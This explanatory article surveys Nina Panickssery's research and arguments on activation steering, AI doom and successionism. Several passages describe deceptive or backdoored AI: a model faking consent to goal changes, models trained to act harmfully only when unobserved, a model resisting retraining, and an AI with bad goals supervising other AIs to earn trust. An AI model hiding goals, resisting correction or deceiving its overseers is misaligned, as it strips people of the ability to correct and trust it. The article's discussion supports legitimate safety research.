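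A third reply compared steering with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, known as rank 1, the addition changes an activation x like this:

x → x + a(b · x)

Here a and b are trained vectors, and the number b · x measures how far x points along b. The update always moves x along a, but by an amount that depends on the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount every time. The commenter pointed out that language models have a few directions in which activations are very large and nearly constant. If b lies along one of these, b · x can be close to 1 for every input, and the update becomes x + a, which is ordinary steering. Someone who already has a steering vector could therefore write it into the weights without any training.

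The similarity also appears in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where fine-tuned models generalise surprisingly far beyond their training examples. In many of them, LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. This weakens the contrast in Panickssery's note, since training and steering can end up making the same change. They still find the vector differently, because training optimises it to produce the wanted outputs, while CAA takes an average with no guarantee that it will produce them.

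### Could steering reach a deceptive model?

An older argument for steering concerns models that hide their goals. A commenter on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* imagined a model that always agrees to let people change its goals but secretly wants to keep them. Fine-tuning it to agree would only reinforce the pretense. Contrastive activation addition also uses the model's activations for a refusal, so the steering vector might reveal the hidden motive. The commenter then wondered whether a prompt containing the refusal would do the same.

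Turner replied with an analogy to explain how CAA can add to fine-tuning. A hungry person may already turn towards the donut shop every time, but adding the difference between their mood near the shop and their mood far from it would still make them want donuts more. He was not sure that language models work this way.

Later experiments tested part of the idea on models that researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when told in the prompt that nobody was watching. Those researchers tried CAA using only prompts where the models behaved well. Adding their vector produced harmful choices, but so did subtracting it, so they had not found a direction that controlled the behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports more success on one of these models, using a vector trained on a single example of good behaviour. Adding the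 best such vector turned 93% of good choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83% of harmful choices into good ones.

So steering can bring out behaviour that a model normally hides, although plain CAA did not do so here. The figures are for the best of several vectors, and the experiment did not compare steering with fine-tuning. According to the same post, Turner's group at Google DeepMind found that trained steering vectors no longer beat prompting for truthfulness on Gemini 1.5. Its writer argues that this matters less for safety, because a deceptive model may ignore a prompt asking it to be honest.

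### Her other research on shaping behaviour

Panickssery also studied whether a model can recognise its own writing, with Christopher Ackerman, an independent researcher. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, a 2025 conference paper, they showed the model texts by itself and by people and asked which were its own. The chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own texts from human ones, but the base version could not, which suggests that the chat model learned during later training what its own writing looks like. They also found a vector connected with this judgement, and adding or subtracting it made the model claim or deny that it had written a text. This work used steering to test an idea about the model, a use that her October note did not criticise.

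A related problem is that a chat model may lose track of who wrote what, because special tokens mark only where each turn begins. In *Role embeddings*, a preliminary report from January 2025, Panickssery and Ackerman added information about the author to every token and fine-tuned Llama 3 to use it. This protected the model against one type of attack better than fine-tuning alone, without reducing its general abilities. Panickssery has also co-written several papers on why models refuse harmful requests and how attackers get around those refusals.

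Her work on pretraining data is closest to the approach she recommends in the note. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), a team at Anthropic that included Panickssery used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in training text, removed it, and trained new models from scratch on the rest. The filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge by about a third, and their performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same.

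## What does she argue about AI risk and humanity's future?

Panickssery takes the danger from AI seriously and favours caution, but she thinks nobody has good grounds to be nearly certain that it will kill everyone. She also opposes letting AI replace humanity, even if the AI has excellent values. She thinks human experts will stay useful for longer than many people who predict rapid automation expect.

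### Replacing humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Panickssery's May 2025 essay against it starts from utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing. If an AI could bring about more wellbeing than people do, a utilitarian should accept it as a replacement.

Panickssery bases her argument against successionism on a preference for her own kind, which she attributes to biology and compares to her preference for her family. She would not choose to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She argues that successionists deny this preference altogether. The objection she hears most often is that counting only biological humans as valuable is arbitrary. She agrees that such a definition of value would be hard to justify, but her argument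 does not depend on it. She does not object to people who think extinction is nearly inevitable and want a worthy AI to outlive humanity.

She accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation grows out of the last and people endorse the process. She compares this to the evolution of chimps into humans, and contrasts it with a world where chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

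Some people asked whether she would then accept the same evolution at high speed inside a computer. She thought she might, if the digital copies of her family were faithful and every later generation lived a full life in the simulation. She set the second condition because she values her children for themselves, whether or not they produce grandchildren. She was less sure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but leaned towards yes if she could reflect on each step. In practice, she thinks that biology already offers a reliable path to improvement and that looking for a faster one is too risky.

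Successionists answer that this partiality toward humans is arbitrary, and her appeal to biology is easy to attack. One commenter reported an equally hardwired urge to hurt opponents, which they work hard to suppress. So a preference can be biological even if nobody should act on it. Another reader saw a difference, because people can reject urges that sabotage their other goals and keep the rest. The response was that preferring humans also has a downside, since a world with no room for sentient AIs would contain less joy and less variety of thought.

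This criticism overstates Panickssery's claim. She admitted in the comments that she had used moral language loosely. She prefers her family to other people's but would find it odd to tell other people to do the same. She does expect them to want, as she does, their own descendants and the species to continue. This argument cannot prove a successionist wrong, but it gives everyone else a reason to reject replacing humanity with AI.

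A harder question for her is what "kind" means. One commenter argued that anyone content to be replaced by their grandchildren is already a successionist and disagrees only about the terms. Panickssery cannot mean biology alone, because she might accept faithful digital copies. Continuity and consent seem to matter most in her examples, but consent may depend on when people give it. Another reader said they now fully endorse changes in their character that had horrified their younger self. Generations could disagree in the same way, and she does not settle whose approval would count.

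Other readers thought that an AI properly aligned with what people value would pose no such threat. They expected it to start from a world that already contains people and improve it without replacing them. Panickssery saw no reason to assume that "the right thing to do" would match her wish for descendants.

In October 2025 Panickssery also rejected the common compromise that humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI but is far from ready. She argued that people can say this about anything, because nobody can prove much about the distant future. She guessed that even if human intelligence were proven to have reached its limit, most people would not want their biological descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered.

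### How certain is doom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning.

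In her May essay, Panickssery called the risk of extinction from AI "low in absolute terms". In *Book review*, her full review of 18 September, she agreed that building superintelligence carries a significant risk. The statements are compatible because she doubts that superintelligence is close, but she gave no probability for either risk. Two posts from July 2023 that collect arguments against existential risk are poor evidence of her opinion. She presented the first as an "ideological Turing test", an exercise in stating a view well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

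Her main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares show that something is possible and then treat it as nearly certain. For example, they point out that people correctly predicted aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets because the laws of physics allowed them. Panickssery calls this a selection effect, because a fair test would count how many of the things people once thought possible happened. Rob Bensinger, who defends the book, later told her the passage was about inventions that look feasible and worth a sustained effort. She found this more plausible but hard to evaluate.

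She then questions the step from capable AI to AI with one overriding goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on many difficult tasks rewards persistence, so a model eventually learns to pursue goals in general. Panickssery accepts that training finds increasingly general solutions, but argues that it need not find the most general one, and that nobody knows whether that solution would be a single coherent goal. A language model in 2025 pursued the goal of writing a poem only when someone asked for one.

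She thinks that if a model did settle on one goal, it would more likely be something like "follow the human's instruction", because most of its training tasks have that in common. In the book's story about a superintelligent AI called Sable, training against deception produces only shallow inhibitions, while an alien goal drives the AI's behaviour. Panickssery sees no reason why training would instil an unintended goal more deeply than the intended lessons.

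The book also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to avoid retraining. Panickssery replies that researchers had first trained this model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that it resisted later training to be harmful. It was trying to keep a goal its developers had given it. This is a fair answer to the claim about alien goals, but the experiment still shows a model resisting correction, which would be dangerous if the first round of training had gone wrong.

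In her full review, Panickssery changed one argument from an earlier piece, which she wrote in response to the blogger Scott Alexander's review before reading the book. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who care about other things. In the earlier piece, Panickssery answered that humans are a successful species. A LessWrong user objected in *A review of Nina Panickssery's review of Scott Alexander's review* that bacteria are doing far better in evolutionary terms, and that people who truly wanted copies of their DNA could put it into bacteria. She conceded the point. Her full review argues instead that evolution selects genes, so people who ask whether whole humans share its "goal" are looking at the wrong level.

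In the discussion under the same post, she was asked whether she doubted that such powerful AI would arrive or that it would turn out ruthless. She said she doubted both, even over the next century. She cited limits on data and computing power, the way training algorithms behave, and the safety measures that labs already take. She also expected warning signs if she was wrong. As a possible bet, she gave a less than 10% chance that economic growth would exceed 10% in any single year of the next ten.

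The most detailed defence of the book is *The title is reasonable*, which the LessWrong user Raemon posted two days after her full review. Raemon stresses that the book's thesis applies only to an AI that is able to outmanoeuvre all of humanity and is built with methods whose results developers cannot predict well. Someone who expects slow progress or much better understanding of AI can therefore still accept the thesis. Raemon also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares explaining that they meant their title the way someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, without ruling out a miracle cure.

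This answers Panickssery's objections about timing, but not her doubts about goals, because those concern what would happen if somebody built such an AI. The poison comparison also assumes the drink is known to be deadly, which she disputes. Raemon has a better reply on goals. Months of open-ended research require an AI to notice problems, set new goals and keep looking for ways around obstacles. Developers will want AIs that can do this, and such an AI would do better at its goals if it did not have to obey. Panickssery's evidence comes mostly from models that had done much less independent work.

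Panickssery and Raemon come closest to agreeing on whether there is a sharp line between safe and deadly AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can correct mistakes before superintelligence arrives but not after. Panickssery thinks an AI might be able to kill everyone only if it had years or huge resources, which would leave time to respond. If progress is gradual, she thinks it could be sensible to keep developing AI and use it to improve safety. Raemon finds a similar argument interesting but still wants to start work on a global pause now, since reaching an agreement would take years.

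### The cost of exaggeration

Panickssery replied to Raemon that she was risk-averse enough to be tempted to press a button that would peacefully stop AI progress, even if the danger were tiny. But she argued that no such button exists, and that attempts to stop AI could add more risk than they remove. She also worried about a community that strongly believes in doom while implying that the case for it takes many subtle steps to understand. She knew caring, intelligent people who had put their lives on hold and made what she considered bad decisions because they expected either extinction or utopia. She wanted people to recognize that exaggerating the risk can do harm, but she was not asking them to understate it.

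Raemon responds to the charge of exaggeration by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely believe their title, as years of consistent writing show. This clears them of dishonesty, but a sincere mistake would cause the harms Panickssery describes just as easily. False reassurance could do much more harm, though, so her argument depends on her being right that the risk is well below what the book claims.

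A similar dispute followed the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book. In the exchange in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one side argued that nobody can be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The other side answered that the book makes a much stronger claim than that. Panickssery's position falls between them, since a modest risk of extinction justifies caution but not a message of certain doom.

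Her review also reached readers outside AI research. In *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, the technical writer Johnson (2026) quoted her on the book's overconfidence. Johnson enjoyed the book but finished it no more worried about superintelligence than before.

### What is a utility maximiser?

Many arguments for AI doom assume that smarter AIs will behave more like utility maximisers. In a September 2025 post, Panickssery asked what "more like" could mean, since almost any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score). A stone, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives the top score to lying still.

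Her example is a person who prefers to hold a red apple at odd hours and a green one at even hours. A trader could charge this person a small fee to swap apples every hour. After a day, the person would have the apple they started with and less money, which looks irrational.

But suppose the person gets one point for each hour with the preferred colour and loses c points for each swap. Someone who starts with the wrong colour and never swaps has the right one for 12 hours a day and scores 12. Someone who swaps every hour scores 24 − 24c, which is higher whenever c is less than half a point. Swapping is then a mistake only if the person's preferences are not allowed to depend on the time.

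Panickssery concluded that the phrase needs a restriction on which utility functions count, and she considered several. Choosing the simplest function does not help, because wanting the most valuable coins is no more rational than wanting the largest ones. Counting violations of the standard axioms of rational choice gives few degrees of difference, since there are only four. Measuring the resources an agent wastes fails for the same reason as the apple example, because the agent could be accepting any loss to satisfy an unusual preference.

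She found two restrictions more promising. The first is that preferences should stay stable over time, because an agent without stable preferences would lose resources to competitors that have them. Stability alone is not enough. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is much weaker than the modern program Stockfish, yet both maximise perfectly if each program's utility function is a table of the moves it makes in every position. She therefore added a second restriction, that preferences should survive small, arbitrary-seeming disturbances, since an agent that changes its mind over tiny details will struggle in a noisy world.

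Her combined answer is tentative, and someone still has to judge which disturbances are arbitrary. Moving one pawn by one square barely alters a chessboard, but it can change the best move.

One commenter preferred to start from coherence theorems, which show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of waste must act as if it were maximising a utility function. The commenter pointed to a version for agents that care about some future state of the world. Such an agent cannot justify the apple swaps by saying it enjoyed each hour, because their only lasting effect is that it has less money. Panickssery asked whether "reasonable" then meant caring about the future, and the commenter said yes.

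Another reader thought the apple example misread ordinary preferences. The railway isn't cheating people who take the train to work in the morning and home in the evening, because they want to be in different places at different times. Likewise, someone who eats a plum today and a cherry tomorrow may like variety. On this view, an observer who sees incoherent preferences may have misunderstood what those preferences are about.

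A third commenter treated "utility maximiser" as a description that is useful when it predicts behaviour with few exceptions. For example, "tries to win" describes a strong Go program well, except when the program faces a particular cyclic pattern of stones that it consistently misjudges. The more exceptions an observer has to add, the less rational the program looks.

None of these definitions specifies what an AI would want. An AI that reliably followed instructions could have preferences as stable as those of one that wanted to destroy humanity, so evidence that AIs are becoming more coherent would not by itself support the book's prediction about their goals.

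### Human experts and automation

In early 2025, Panickssery argued in *Nina Panickssery's Shortform* that people who expect rapid automation underestimate the need for human experts. She said someone would have to audit AI systems, take responsibility for them, keep them on track and set their overall direction. She expected people to realise that this oversight was necessary for safety, which would create demand for experts who could provide it. She returned to the subject in a Substack essay that June.

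A commenter agreed that oversight is a job, and noted that most farm jobs had disappeared without leaving people idle. But farm workers could move to jobs that machines could not do, whereas AI might be better than people at the new jobs from the start. The commenter added that an AI with bad goals might supervise other AIs very well for as long as this served its purposes, so good performance would not prove that it was safe to hand over the role. This last point partly supports Panickssery, because it is a reason to keep humans in charge even when AI does the work better, but it does not show that competing companies would pay for human overseers.

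In her April 2025 essay on programmers' jobs, Panickssery similarly argued that a naive reading of results from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, made AI look more capable than it was. Contest problems are short and come with clear tests, while much of an engineer's work is deciding what to build and fitting it into a large existing system.

AI has since become much better at contests. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the division for open-ended problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reported that an OpenAI model beat the top human competitors a year later, but it also described human programmers as not yet obsolete.

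Evidence on jobs also fits her prediction so far. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) discusses an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. They chose software engineering as their example because few regulations slow AI adoption there, so other professions should be better protected. Willison notes that the data still do not show AI causing mass unemployment.

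The work has changed much more. By December 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs and did a growing share of their research. Panickssery had said in her September 2025 review that people overrated AI coding assistants, but she was judging much weaker tools. That October she proposed a test, which was to ask how much the next model would be delayed without AI. This would still be more informative than the share of code AI writes.

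Employment figures cannot settle that question either. Companies may keep engineers because human judgement improves the result, because someone has to be accountable, or because organisations change slowly. Only the first two reasons support Panickssery's argument, and the first could weaken as AI improves.
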